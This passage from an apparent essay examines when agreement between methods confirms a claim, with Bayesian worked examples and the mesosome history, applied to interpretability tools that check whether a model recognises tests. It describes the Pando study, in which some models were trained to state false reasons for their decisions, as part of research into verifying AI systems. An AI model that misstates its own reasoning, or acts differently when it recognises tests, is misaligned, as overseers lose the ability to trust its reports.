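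An appendix proves, without using likelihood ratios to measure support, that the second piece of evidence, $E_2$, always raises the probability of $H$ further after $E_1$. Suppose it did not. Then the probability of $E_2$ given $E_1$ alone would be at least as high as its probability if $H$ is true, and no higher than its probability if $H$ is false. So $E_2$ would be at least as probable if $H$ is false as if it is true, which contradicts the condition that it supports $H$.

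For Stegenga and Menon, a shared assumption is a problem only if it is also doubtful. They don't require two methods to have no assumptions in common, and they doubt that any real pair meets that standard. If both methods rely on a theory as secure as wave optics, there is almost no chance that they agree because the theory is false. By this standard, it is harmless that a probe and a feature dictionary both rely on ordinary matrix arithmetic, but their shared assumption that properties lie along straight lines is doubtful enough to matter.

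### Six tests of one purified substance

In the first half of the twentieth century, biologists were trying to find out what genes are made of. They knew that if they injected mice with a live harmless strain of pneumococcus bacteria and a heat-killed deadly strain, the live bacteria became deadly and took on the smooth appearance of the dead ones. Something from the dead bacteria had apparently caused a hereditary change. Most biologists expected it to be a protein, because proteins vary a great deal, whereas DNA seemed to be a repetitive structural molecule.

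In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty published evidence that the substance was DNA. Stegenga and Menon list six results:

- Its proportions of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and phosphorus were close to those expected of DNA.
- Enzymes that break down protein and RNA had no effect on it.
- An enzyme that breaks down DNA stopped it from working.
- It absorbed ultraviolet light as DNA does.
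- It moved in an electric field as DNA does.
- Its molecular weight was typical of DNA.

These tests use quite different chemistry and physics, but the team ran them all on material isolated and purified by a single method. Critics suspected that some protein had survived the purification and was causing the effect. The chemical tests of the time could miss up to 5% protein. The protein-destroying enzymes might also have failed, especially if nucleic acid was covering the protein.

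Even if the critics were right, a sample that was 95% DNA would have had roughly the composition, ultraviolet absorption, electrical behaviour and molecular weight of DNA, so a seventh measurement of the same kind would hardly have helped. The critics needed a further explanation for the result with the DNA-destroying enzyme, because destroying an inert ingredient should not stop a protein from working. Doubts about the purification therefore weakened some of the six tests much more than others, although all of them depended on it.

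The critics' objection was reasonable, though the claim turned out to be true. Tests that share a weak point support a claim less than the same number of independent tests would, but that doesn't make the claim false.

In interpretability, a shared set of prompts can play the same role as the purification step. Suppose a team extracts a "being tested" direction from 16 pairs of prompts, then uses an explainer model to describe the texts that score highest, looks for similar dictionary features, and steers the target model along the direction. If the test prompts in the 16 pairs were also more formal than the others, the direction partly represents formality, and all three analyses may be picking that up. A second team that wrote its own prompts would probably add more evidence than a fourth analysis of the same direction.

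### Two clues that count against each other

Avery's tests did not use independent means, but Stegenga and Menon also describe a case in which the means are independent and agreement still misleads. A detective has a list of murder suspects, half of them from La Jolla, California. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood at the scene, and the laboratory tests for hair and blood share no doubtful assumptions. The detective then looks up the suspects.

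| Evidence | Matching suspects per 100 from La Jolla | Matching suspects per 100 from elsewhere | Chance that the murderer is from La Jolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Type A blood | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Both | 20 | 40 | 33% |

Either clue alone raises the chance from 50% to 60%, but the two together lower it to 33%. This is because most of the blond suspects from La Jolla don't have type A blood, while every blond suspect from elsewhere does. If hair colour and blood type were independent within each group, 36% of the La Jolla suspects and 16% of the others would have both blond hair and type A blood, and the two clues together would raise the chance to 69%.

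Both laboratory tests are accurate here. The dependence is among the suspects, so the detective could not discover it by checking the equipment. In another of their examples, a nurse reports that a patient is receiving one helpful drug, and a machine reports another. Each report on its own is good news about the patient's survival, but the two drugs combine into a lethal toxin.

Stegenga and Menon admit these cases are contrived and don't suggest they are common. One could also object that if the drugs interact, the two reports were never really independent. They answer that independence of means would then have to be judged separately for each claim, which makes it much more like conditional independence. Their answer seems right, and anyone who makes this objection therefore concedes their main point.

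Something similar could happen with the testing claim. Suppose one method responds to multiple-choice formatting and another to mentions of exam marks, and each cue is more common in prompts that the model recognises as tests. If most prompts with both cues came from students practising for exams, the model could be less likely to recognise a prompt as a test when both methods flagged it than when only one did.

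### Why they expect only a modest gain

Conditional independence rules out such cases. Even so, Stegenga and Menon don't think it provides the "special epistemic oomph" that people expect from agreement. Their proof shows that a second independent piece of evidence raises the probability of a claim, but not by how much. Two pieces with likelihood ratios of 1.1 satisfy all four conditions, and together they raise the probability of a claim from 50% to 55%. They write that there is a "wide gulf" between making something more probable and justifying the belief that it is real.

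They also doubt that experimenters often know whether the conditions hold. Experimenters would have to know how often the methods agree about true claims and how often about false ones, which is hard to know in a complicated experiment.

The conditions guarantee only a modest gain, but the actual gain can be very large, as with the matching patterns of dots. Hacking's inference is consistent with the mathematics if no shared source of artifacts produced both patterns. The two instruments use unrelated physics, which is evidence that none did, but not proof.

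### A worked example

Suppose that two explainer models judge claims about a network, and that half of the claims are true. Each explainer asserts a claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 4. If one explainer asserts a claim, the claim has a probability of 0.80. If both assert it and they are conditionally independent, the ratio is 16 and the probability is

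$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2 + 0.2^2} = \frac{0.64}{0.68} = 0.94$$

Now suppose that the verdicts have a correlation of 0.4, both among true claims and among false ones. When two yes-or-no verdicts each have probability $p$ of being yes, a correlation of $\rho$ changes the chance of two yeses from $p^2$ to $p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$. Here that adds $0.4 \times 0.16 = 0.064$ in both cases:

$$\frac{0.64 + 0.064}{(0.64 + 0.064) + (0.04 + 0.064)} = \frac{0.704}{0.808} = 0.87$$

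The false claims do the damage. The correlated explainers jointly assert 10.4% of them instead of 4%, while their joint assertions of true claims rise only from 64% to 70.4%. As a result, the second explainer multiplies the odds by about 1.7 instead of 4. (The 0.4 is an assumption, although researchers have measured such correlations between language models.)

The correlated pair also agrees more often, with both methods giving the same verdict (asserting or denying) on 81% of claims, compared with 68% for the independent pair. Someone who chose the pair that agrees more often would therefore choose the less informative one.

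Assuming that half of the claims are true is generous. Anthropic reported unspoken test awareness in only 0.3% of turns in ordinary coding sessions. If that is the true rate, then even when two independent explainers of this quality both report test awareness in a given turn, the probability that it is present is still below 5%.

### Why more unanimity can mean less

A mistake can also affect every method at once. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a shared flaw that makes every method assert the claim whether or not it is true. Perhaps all the methods use the same prompts, and the prompts contain a misleading phrase. If there is no flaw, the methods are independent and have the same rates as before. The likelihood ratio for $n$ methods that all assert the claim is then

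$$\frac{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8^n}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2^n}$$

| Methods that all assert the claim | Ratio if no flaw is possible | Ratio with a 10% chance of a flaw | Chance that the flaw is present, if half of such claims are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.9 | 18% |
| 2 | 16 | 5.0 | 25% |
| 3 | 64 | 5.2 | 30% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 3.9 | 40% |
| 10 | about a million | 2.0 | 67% |

Unanimous agreement among three methods is stronger evidence for a claim than unanimous agreement among ten, because these methods often miss true claims. Ten methods working properly would all assert a true claim only 11% of the time, so when all ten assert it, the shared flaw is a better explanation. If the flaw is present, the verdicts are not evidence about the claim, so the likelihood ratio falls towards 1 as more methods agree. It never goes below 1, so ten assertions still support the claim a little.

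Some disagreement can therefore be reassuring. Suppose, a little more realistically, that the flaw makes each method support the claim 95% of the time. The ratio is then 2.6 if all ten methods support the claim but 8.7 if only nine do, because one disagreement makes the flaw much less likely.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) worked through several cases of this kind in *Too good to be true*. In one, a laboratory test for telling British clay from Italian is wrong 30% of the time, and it is applied repeatedly to a Roman pot found in Britain. They suppose that 1% of pots come from makers who add the substance the test detects, and that the test indicates British clay 90% of the time for these pots, wherever they were made. As results indicating British clay accumulate, the probability that the pot is British rises until the fifth result and then falls back towards 50%.

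Their calculation for police line-ups starts from an experiment in which witnesses failed to pick out the culprit 48% of the time. They estimate that witnesses pick an innocent suspect from a fair line-up of six about 13% of the time, and assume that in a biased line-up 90% of witnesses pick the suspect regardless of guilt. If one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three. If one in 100 is biased and the suspect starts with a 50% chance of being guilty, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise that chance to 95%.

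Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if all 23 judges in a capital case voted to convict. The reason given in the Talmud is different. The court had to postpone sentence until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence. Gunn and colleagues calculate that the rule would have reduced false convictions, but they note that the exact curve is unlikely to be right because judges talk to each other.

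Adding more methods that agree can make a claim less likely only if working methods sometimes miss true claims. Computers test whether a large number is prime by repeating a check that every prime passes and any other number fails at least three times in four. More passes therefore never make the number less likely to be prime, but they can raise confidence only so far, because a memory error could make the program accept everything. Gunn and colleagues put the chance of this at $2.6 \times 10^{-13}$ after a month without a restart. That is more than $2^{80}$ times the error rate that cryptographers aim for, and repeating the check cannot reduce it.

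These results depend on the assumptions about the flaw. If a contaminated test still gave a little information about the clay, the probability would fall for a while and then rise again as results accumulated. Nobody knows the chance of a shared flaw for any particular set of interpretability methods, but even a small chance can matter. In the example above, with a 1% chance of a flaw, the ratio never exceeds 36, however many methods agree.

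### Judging independence case by case

If nobody can establish that two methods' errors are independent, this view would make their agreement nearly useless. Stegenga raised a version of this worry in earlier work, complaining that people have no general way to identify the problematic assumptions behind a method. Kuorikoski and Marchionni (2016), in *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena*, reply that scientists don't need one, because they can investigate how particular methods go wrong, for example by trying them on something already well understood or by changing the target and watching the results. Agreement between two methods is evidence if their typical errors have unrelated causes, and the evidence is stronger the less related those causes are.

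Whether two methods are independent in this sense depends on what people use them to find out. Among brain-scanning techniques, fMRI follows oxygen in the blood, while MEG responds to the tiny currents that neurons produce. They are fairly independent ways of telling which area of the brain is active, but not of telling what the person is thinking, because researchers interpret both with the same theories about what each area does. Similarly, suppose the developers of a probe and a verbalizer all assumed that benchmark prompts are the ones a model recognises as tests. The two methods might then be independent evidence that activations differ between two sets of prompts, but not that the difference concerns testing.

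Kuorikoski and Marchionni add that people can learn how reliable an instrument is without a full theory of how it works. In their account, neuroscientists came to trust fMRI while the physics of the signal was still poorly understood, because direct electrical stimulation of a macaque's brain produced matching changes in the scans.

They also discuss experiments on whether people care about fairness, in which players give up money to punish a player who has treated them unfairly. Brain scans taken during the same games are weak confirmation that unfairness is what angers the players, because if some other feature of the game causes the anger, it will affect the behaviour and the scans alike. To get more independent evidence, researchers can change the game, or give players a drug that alters their emotional responses and see whether they still punish. Running a second interpretability method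 on the same prompts has the same weakness as scanning players during the same game.

The philosopher Robert Hudson rejects agreement between methods as a reason for trust. He argues that if one method is reliable, nobody needs the others, and if none is reliable, adding more achieves nothing. Kuorikoski and Marchionni reply that this is false when reliability comes in degrees. The worked example supports their reply, since agreement between two mediocre explainers raised the probability from 0.80 to 0.94. Hudson also objects that if independence is what counts, people should be able to check a method against itself. Kuorikoski and Marchionni accept this. Somebody estimating a population's average height should take more unbiased samples and has no reason to vary the method. But most methods have systematic errors, which repetition does not remove.

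They give a similar answer to the philosopher Schupbach, who objects that wrong results almost always have a possible common cause. They say researchers need to worry only about plausible causes. This advice is sensible for brain scanners, which people have studied for decades, but it is harder to follow for explainer models, because a list of plausible common causes is only as good as people's understanding of how explainers fail.

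### When one instrument does better than two

Evidence from two instruments can be weaker than evidence from one, even when every report is positive. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, assume that an instrument is either perfectly reliable or a randomizer, which gives a positive report with a fixed probability regardless of the truth. In one case, each instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and randomizers give positive reports 20% of the time. Two positive reports from one instrument raise the probability of a hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.80, whereas one positive report from each of two instruments raises it only to 0.77. A randomizer that seldom gives a positive report is unlikely to give two, so two positive reports from the same instrument suggest that it is reliable.

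The result depends on how unreliable instruments behave. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, replaced the randomizers with biased instruments, which give the same answer every time. With the numbers above, a second report from the same instrument would then leave the probability at 0.65, while a report from a second instrument would raise it to 0.77. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, prove that with biased instruments, fully separate sources of error are always better than fully shared ones. However, testing different consequences of the hypothesis does not always help, and they conclude that the preference for variety is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

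Explainer models can confabulate at random or make the same kind of error each time, so the choice between repeating a method and changing it depends on which failure is more likely.

### Models with a common core

Harris denies that mathematical models can have the independence this view requires. Harris is criticizing a 2010 article in which Kuorikoski and Marchionni, with the philosopher Aki Lehtinen, defended relying on agreement between models that share core assumptions but differ in their simplifications. They proposed that if a result is true in the real world, the chance of deriving it from one model should be independent of the chance of deriving it from another.

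Harris compares this with bathroom scales. Suppose a person steps on several scales from different makers, and all show 300 pounds. Someone who already knows that the person weighs 300 pounds can't use one scale's reading to better predict the next, because each scale responds to the weight and there is no reason to suspect a common fault.

Some models of predators and prey share the core assumption that more predators mean fewer prey, and more prey mean more predators. The best-known one implies that a poison harmful to both species will increase the prey and reduce the predators. If someone knows that this happens in nature but not why, learning that one model implies it should make them more confident that another model with the same core does too. The results are therefore not conditionally independent, and no choice of simplifications could make them so, because the method requires the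 models to share a core.

Harris then considers an improved version, in which people already know that the core assumption causes the result. They would already expect both models to produce it, so the success of one seems less informative about the other. But the models usually also share some simplifications, which makes their successes dependent again. Even models with entirely different simplifications may not be independent. For example, if at most one of two formulas for how predators catch prey can be adequate, success with one is a reason to expect failure with the other.

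In *The Unity of Robustness*, Dethier disputes the contrast between models and measurements, arguing that the same factors determine how strongly agreement supports a claim in both cases. Interpretability methods are partly measurements and partly models, so Harris's objection applies to whatever part of an agreement comes from their assumptions about how networks store information. For example, finding a "test" feature in one dictionary is a reason to expect it in another that also treats concepts as directions, even for someone who already knows whether the network represents tests.

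### A small gain without full independence

Lehtinen (2024), in *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, concedes that the condition in the 2010 article fails, but denies that a small increase in confidence requires it. Before a researcher varies a model, the result might come from the core or from one of the false simplifications. If the result survives when one simplification is replaced with another, neither was necessary for it. Suspicion then shifts away from those two simplifications and partly towards the core. The gain in confidence is larger if people had strongly suspected those simplifications.

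High confidence in a result requires every assumption in the family of models to be either true or demonstrably unnecessary. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* gives a toy case in which two formulas differ in one part and share another. Swapping them shows that the result doesn't depend on the parts that differ, but this brings no real benefit if the shared part is false and produces the result. Likewise, the many differences among the twelve group-selection models did not show that their shared assumptions were true or unnecessary.

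Measurements also allow a gain without full independence, as the correlated explainers showed by raising the probability from 0.80 to 0.87. After one method has asserted a claim, an assertion by a second method multiplies the odds by

$$\frac{P(E_2 \mid E_1, H)}{P(E_2 \mid E_1, \neg H)}$$

In the worked example, this ratio is 0.88/0.52, or about 1.7. The second method helps whenever it is more likely to repeat a correct assertion than a mistaken one, which makes the ratio greater than 1.

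That is a much weaker requirement than independence, but methods can fail to meet it. Suppose the two explainers are independent on true claims and have a correlation of 0.9 on false ones. The second then repeats 80% of the first one's correct assertions and 92% of its mistakes. After two assertions, the claim's probability is 0.78, slightly lower than after one. With these error rates, a second assertion stops raising the probability once the correlation on false claims reaches 0.75. Measuring that correlation requires a set of claims already known to be false.

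## The view that each method must be tested before its agreement counts

Researchers can also use claims with known answers to test one method at a time. Hudson thinks establishing one method's reliability matters far more than agreement between several. In *Seeing Things* (2014), he argues that scientists use reliable process reasoning, meaning they trust a result because they have reason to trust the process that produced it. Stegenga, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reads Hudson as saying that scientists should rely on the single most reliable method available and that less reliable ones "can be simply and safely ignored."

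Hudson does see a use for other methods. In what he calls targeted testing, scientists who can't choose between hypotheses look for independent evidence that one of their methods is working properly. Finding it raises their confidence in the method, and so in the hypothesis it supports.

Stegenga objects, as Kuorikoski and Marchionni do, that reliability comes in degrees. Suppose one small randomised trial suggests that a drug cuts the risk of death by 2%, while ten large studies of a less trusted design suggest that it raises the risk by 1%. A doctor would be foolish to ignore the ten studies. The objection seems right, but it is compatible with a weaker version of Hudson's view, in which agreement is worth little until people know something about how each method performs.

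### Hudson's case against agreement

Hudson's later *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science* (2026) develops his objection that a method could be checked against itself. If agreement needed only conditional independence to count, he says, a scientist could take a barely reliable procedure, repeat it with trivial changes, and push the probability of a claim up towards its limit. Science doesn't work like that, so Hudson concludes that the argument from independent agreement is unsound.

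Hudson says that assuming the claim is true is enough to make the runs conditionally independent. But runs with the same systematic error are not conditionally independent, and Hudson himself attributes the problem to causes that the runs share and that are unrelated to the truth. His argument therefore works only against people who assume independence without checking for it.

Another of Hudson's examples is harder to answer. Salmon had argued that if several witnesses agree on a cab's licence plate number, they are probably right, even if none of them is especially reliable. A plate with six letters or digits has more than two billion possible values, so ten witnesses would not agree by luck. Hudson supposes that the driver has a trick plate, which hides the real number and displays another. All ten witnesses read the displayed number correctly but are wrong about the car's number, so their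 agreement shows only that they saw the same thing. Similarly, two interpretability methods could both correctly report something present in a network's activations that has no effect on what the network does.

Hudson would rather use different methods to find out different things. In the sixteenth century, one person might have believed that the sun goes round the earth because the Church taught it, another because Copernicus's arguments seemed weak, and a third because of reading Ptolemy. A fourth reason for the same belief would have helped little. Galileo's observations of Jupiter's moons and the phases of Venus were much more useful, because they concerned other properties of the heavens and didn't fit the belief. For the testing claim, this would mean using one method to find out which prompts the model distinguishes and another to find out what changes when researchers alter its activations,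 then checking whether the results fit together.

### The structure that came from the fixative

Hudson's main historical example is the mesosome, and people have drawn opposite conclusions about agreement from the same few facts about its history.

An electron microscope needs a vacuum and very thin specimens, so biologists had to preserve bacteria before looking inside them. They usually fixed the cells with osmium tetroxide, embedded them in resin and cut them into slices. Nanninga (2023) recalls in *Molecular Cytology of ‘Little Animals’* that Chapman and Hillier described membranous bodies near the edge of the cell in such slices in 1953. In 1960 Fitz-James found one in the middle of *Bacillus megaterium* and named it the mesosome. Woutera van Iterson, who ran the Amsterdam laboratory where Nanninga worked, thought these bodies were the bacterial equivalent of mitochondria, which supply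 energy in more complex cells.

Mesosomes also seemed to answer an open question, which was how a dividing bacterium separates its two copies of DNA. In an influential model from 1963, the growing cell membrane pulled the copies apart, and mesosomes often appeared to touch both the DNA and the membrane. Antoinette Ryter, working from series of slices, proposed that mesosomes attached the DNA to the membrane and split in two when the cell divided.

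Microscopists found evidence of mesosomes in cells they had frozen quickly and broken open, as well as in slices. Two papers from 1968, one of them by Nanninga, described mesosomes in frozen *Bacillus subtilis*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology* (2012), biologists believed in mesosomes for more than twenty years and at first saw them under a variety of conditions.

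Freezing let researchers leave out the chemical fixative. Others had found that frozen yeast could go on growing after it thawed, so the technique could produce pictures of cells that had been alive until they were fractured. Nanninga froze and fractured unfixed *B. subtilis* and concluded that there were no mesosomes. Mesosomes appeared when he treated the cells with osmium tetroxide before freezing them. *The Bacterial Nucleoid*, a recollection by a colleague from the same laboratory, gives the same account.

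Nanninga writes that his conference talks met with "disbelief and sometimes outspoken hostility". He ended his 1971 paper by advising only that "some care is needed" with chemically fixed material, though his real opinion was stronger. After further experiments with fixatives, most microbiologists had concluded by the mid-1980s that the fixative produced the mesosomes.

### What exposed the mistake

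The historian Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that the mesosome episode counts against agreement as a test of what is real. For about fifteen years, microscopists had treated pictures from a variety of preparations as support for mesosomes, which turned out to be artifacts. In his view, agreement between methods also did not help them "decide reliably between conflicting observations". He compared the case to a circle that the sociologist Harry Collins had described in the search for gravitational waves, in which scientists judge an instrument by whether it gives the right result, and judge the result by whether it came from a good instrument. On his account, no general rule exposed the error, and microscopists changed their minds for largely social reasons.

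Sylvia Culp replied in *Defending Robustness* (1994) that biologists were right to accept mesosomes while a diverse body of evidence supported them, and right to drop them when the evidence against them became more diverse. On this account, agreement between methods eventually exposed the error. But for a while, each side had several methods in its favour. To apply Culp's rule during those years, a biologist would have needed a way to measure which body of evidence was more robust, and the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that nobody has produced one.

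Hudson rejected Culp's reading in *Mesosomes* (1999). He argued that if microbiologists had reasoned from agreement, they would never have believed in mesosomes. They believed in them because they thought electron microscopy of fixed cells was reliable, and they stopped when experiments showed that the fixatives damage membranes. The philosopher Marcel Weber takes a similar view, but he thinks biologists found that fixatives cause mesosomes by the same reasoning they would use to find any other cause. More recent work fits this account. *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont* reports structures like mesosomes in *B. subtilis* grown with a toxin that damages the cell's outer layers, and few in untreated cells.

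Nanninga's experiment supports Hudson and Weber more than Culp. He used the same technique twice and changed one thing, so the result did not depend on how many methods supported each side. A third or fourth preparation that used osmium tetroxide would have been useless, even if its other steps were very different.

But somebody had to establish that freeze-fracturing was reliable too, and Nanninga's account of this is less tidy than Hudson's theory. The inventors of the technique had misread their pictures, thinking that cells broke along the inner or outer surface of a membrane, until Daniel Branton argued in 1966 that the break runs through the middle. Nanninga tested Branton's idea in two ways. He made replicas of both halves of the same broken bacterium and compared them. He also fractured some fixed cells, thawed and sliced them, and examined the breaks by ordinary electron microscopy.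 Both tests confirmed Branton's idea.

So the slices of fixed cells that were misleading people about mesosomes also helped to show how to read the pictures that exposed the mistake. Agreement between the two techniques was useful here because it concerned the path of a break through a membrane, and people had good reason to trust the slices about that. Hudson could call this targeted testing. Stegenga remarks in a review that Hudson has to work hard to distinguish targeted testing from the reasoning he rejects, and in this case there is very little difference between the two. Hudson is right that someone has to test each method, but often they can only test it against another method.

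### Consistency as a first test

Biologists could check what they saw by looking again without the fixative. People who explain neural networks often have no equivalent check, so some have looked for a test that doesn't require knowing the right answer. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) propose that each method should first be consistent with itself.

Write $z$ for a case, meaning an input together with the network's output, and $X(z)$ for the explanation that a method gives of it. Let $d'$ measure how different two cases are and $d$ how different two explanations are. A method has explanation method robustness if it gives similar explanations of similar cases and different explanations of different ones:

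$$d'(z_i,z_j)<\varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; d\big(X(z_i),X(z_j)\big)<\delta$$

$$d'(z_i,z_j)>\varepsilon' \;\Rightarrow\; d\big(X(z_i),X(z_j)\big)>\delta'$$

Only when every method has passed do Schuster and Boge compare them. An explanation has explanatory robustness if methods with the same goal agree about the same case:

$$d\big(X(z_i),\phi(\hat X(z_i))\big)<\varepsilon''$$

Here $\hat X$ is the second method, and $\phi$ converts its output into a form comparable with the first method's output. The methods must also give different explanations when one of them is applied to a sufficiently different case, since methods that agree about everything are not responding to the network. Both criteria have a second version that compares whole networks instead of single cases. Researchers must choose thresholds that suit the context. They may also allow some exceptions, because two different cases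 can have the same correct explanation.

Popular methods often fail. Schuster and Boge cite work on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. In one study, adding a constant to every input changed several kinds of map, although the network's predictions stayed the same. In another, two radically different predictions received nearly identical maps. Most kinds of map also look much the same for a trained network as for a random one. In some studies, SHAP and LIME, which score how much each input feature contributed to a prediction, rarely agreed.

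Failing such a test is a good reason to distrust a method, but passing is a much weaker reason to trust it. For example, fixation with osmium tetroxide consistently gave similar pictures of similar bacteria. It also gave different pictures of different bacteria, showing mesosomes in *B. subtilis* but nothing like them in *Escherichia coli*. The technique would have met both conditions even though mesosomes weren't real structures.

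The same thing could easily happen with networks. Suppose an explainer ignores the target model's activations and just summarises the prompt. It would describe two similar exam questions similarly, and an exam question and a recipe differently, so it would pass both conditions for single cases. A second explainer that also summarised the prompt would agree with it, and their joint explanation would count as robust. The stricter version for whole networks would rule out both explainers, because it requires a different explanation when researchers keep the prompt and change the network. However, a method could still pass by responding to a real difference between two networks that is unrelated to the behaviour in question.

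Consistency therefore shows that a method is stable. Schuster and Boge accept that "consistency alone does not ensure correctness", and say it is not yet known how closely their criteria correspond to correct explanations. They suggest testing this on networks whose correct explanation is known.

### Rules planted in 720 models

The simplest way to know what a network relies on is to train it to rely on something you have chosen. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) did this with 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. Each copy learned to answer yes-or-no questions about a car to buy, a film to watch or a possible policy breach. Every question listed ten facts, such as a car's brand, colour, mileage and price, and a randomly generated decision tree used one to four of them to determine the right answer. For example, the right answer might be yes only if oversight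 is low, logging is off and the risk score is above 70. The researchers kept only the models that followed their tree on at least 95% of new cases.

Zhong and colleagues also controlled what the models say about themselves. A third of the models learned to give the true rule as their reason, a third learned to give a false rule based on entirely different facts, and a third learned no explanation at all. This matters because an investigator who can ask a model for its rule doesn't need to look inside it. They think some earlier tests with planted behaviour credited interpretability tools with information that questioning alone would have produced.

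In each test of a tool, GPT-5.1 received ten random questions with the model's answers, plus the tool's output on those questions, and tried to work out the rule behind the answers. GPT-4.1 then applied the proposed rule to 90 other questions. One agent received only the ten questions and answers, so a tool's value is how much better an agent does with the tool than this agent does without it.

| What the agent had besides the ten samples | Accuracy, no explanation trained | Accuracy, true explanation trained | Accuracy, false explanation trained |
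|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Feature dictionary | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| The model's own stated reason | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |

Gradients measure how much the answer would shift if part of the input changed slightly, and relevance patching refines this idea. The logit lens translates a model's intermediate activations into likely next words. Each accuracy has a 90% confidence interval of about two points either way.

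The agent scored between 3.7 and 6.4 points higher with relevance patching than with samples alone, and just under 3 points higher with plain gradients. The feature dictionary, the logit lens and circuit tracing never raised its score by more than half a point, and circuit tracing sometimes lowered it. A program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten samples, without using the models' internals, scored 78.5% on the models trained to give false reasons, almost the same as the agent with relevance patching. The program had an advantage because it searched only for trees, and the rule was a tree.

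Accuracy understates what relevance patching found, because an agent can identify the right facts and still get the thresholds wrong. Zhong and colleagues also scored how well the facts in each proposed rule matched those in the true rule, using F1, which penalises both missing and extra facts. On models with no trained explanation, relevance patching scored 78.4% and samples alone 61.6%. The dictionary, the logit lens and circuit tracing all scored between 60% and 64%.

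GPT-5.1 might have failed to use good information, so Zhong and colleagues also examined the tools' raw scores on 80 of the car models. They measured how much of the variation in each tool's scores depended on which fact it was scoring, and how much on whether that fact was in the rule. For relevance patching, whether the fact was in the rule accounted for about 56% of the variation. For the logit lens it accounted for about 2%, while the identity of the fact accounted for 47%. The logit lens was mostly responding to the mention of a price, for example, whether or not the price affected the answer. As with Hudson's trick plate, the tool detected something that was really there but didn't answer the question.

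### Agreement that comes from the samples

Suppose a researcher who doesn't know the planted rule gives the same ten samples to an agent with a feature dictionary and an agent with the logit lens, and both propose a rule that depends on price and mileage. Neither tool helped in *Pando*, so both agents probably got the rule from the samples. The researcher might reasonably feel encouraged because the tools work quite differently, but agents with no tools would probably have agreed too.

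The effect could be large. If two agents each judge 75% of a model's yes-or-no decisions correctly and their errors are independent, they agree on 62.5% of decisions, and when they agree they are right 90% of the time. If both instead repeat what the samples suggest, they agree on every decision and are still right only 75% of the time.

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on what a tool can add. Let $D$ be the samples, $V$ the model's stated reason, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new question and $Y$ the model's answer to it. Then the best achievable gain in accuracy satisfies

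$$0 \le \text{gain} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

where $I$ is the information that the tool's output carries about the answer once everything else is known. If the tool carries none, the gain is exactly zero. The samples are still informative in that case, so an agent with a useless tool can produce sensible explanations that match other people's.

One remedy is to run an agent that sees only the samples and give little weight to any conclusion it shares with the tools. If two tools both point to a rule that the samples did not suggest, the samples can't be the source of the match. Giving each tool a different set of samples would also help. People who score explanations by how well they match don't usually take either precaution. A catalogue of evaluation methods from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) lists 19 papers that compare explanation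 methods with one another. Some treat one method as the standard, and others take high agreement as a sign that the explanations are reliable. The catalogue also cites a warning that this may spread biases the methods share.

*Pando* contains some evidence about how much other methods add to one that has passed a test. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code, an AI coding agent, spend about 25 hours trying to improve on their best tools. It tried 78 variants, including combinations of gradients, relevance patching and the models' stated reasons. The best variant beat relevance patching by one or two points of accuracy, mostly within the margin of error, and by about two to five points in naming the right facts. Some of the improvement came from better prompts and formatting. Such small gains are roughly what Hudson would predict, although combining methods to make a better guess differs somewhat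 from using one to confirm another.

Researchers could also use planted rules to find out how often two tested methods make the same mistakes, a question Hudson doesn't ask. Zhong and colleagues have released all their models, so anyone could count how often two tools return the same wrong fact. That count would directly measure false agreement, at least for rules of this kind.

### Planted answers and natural ones

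One objection is that these planted rules may be unlike anything a network learns by itself. They use at most four facts, all stated openly in the prompt. The researchers installed them by slightly adjusting some of a small model's attention weights. If a large model tends to recognise tests, that tendency developed over much longer training and may depend on cues that nobody has identified.

Zhong and colleagues accept that success in *Pando* would not guarantee success elsewhere. They argue that failure is still informative, since a tool that can't find a simple planted rule is unlikely to find a harder natural one. This is plausible for most of the tools but less convincing for the feature dictionaries, which came from a public collection made for Gemma 2 before anyone planted the rules. They may have had no feature for a rule that the model learned later, so a dictionary could fail this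 test and still describe the original model well.

Schuster and Boge write that, without a solution to the problem of missing answers, the consistency of explanations is generally the only available means of making them more trustworthy. That may be true of a particular explanation of a particular network, but people can test the methods themselves on planted rules before using them anywhere else. The main uncertainty is whether the test results carry over to natural cases, and a second method can help with that.

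Suppose that a method supports 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones when tested on planted rules, and that half the claims under study are true. If these rates also hold for natural networks, a claim the method supports is 80% likely to be true. If there is a 30% chance that the method instead supports every claim about natural networks, that probability falls to 66%. Support from a second method with the same test results and the same chance of failure raises it to 79% if the two methods fail independently, but only to 70% if they always fail together.

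In this example, agreement between two tested methods is slightly weaker evidence than a finding from one method whose test results are certain to carry over. A researcher with time for only one more experiment might therefore do better to test a method on a more realistic planted rule than to run another method.

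## The view that a further method counts when it excludes a rival explanation

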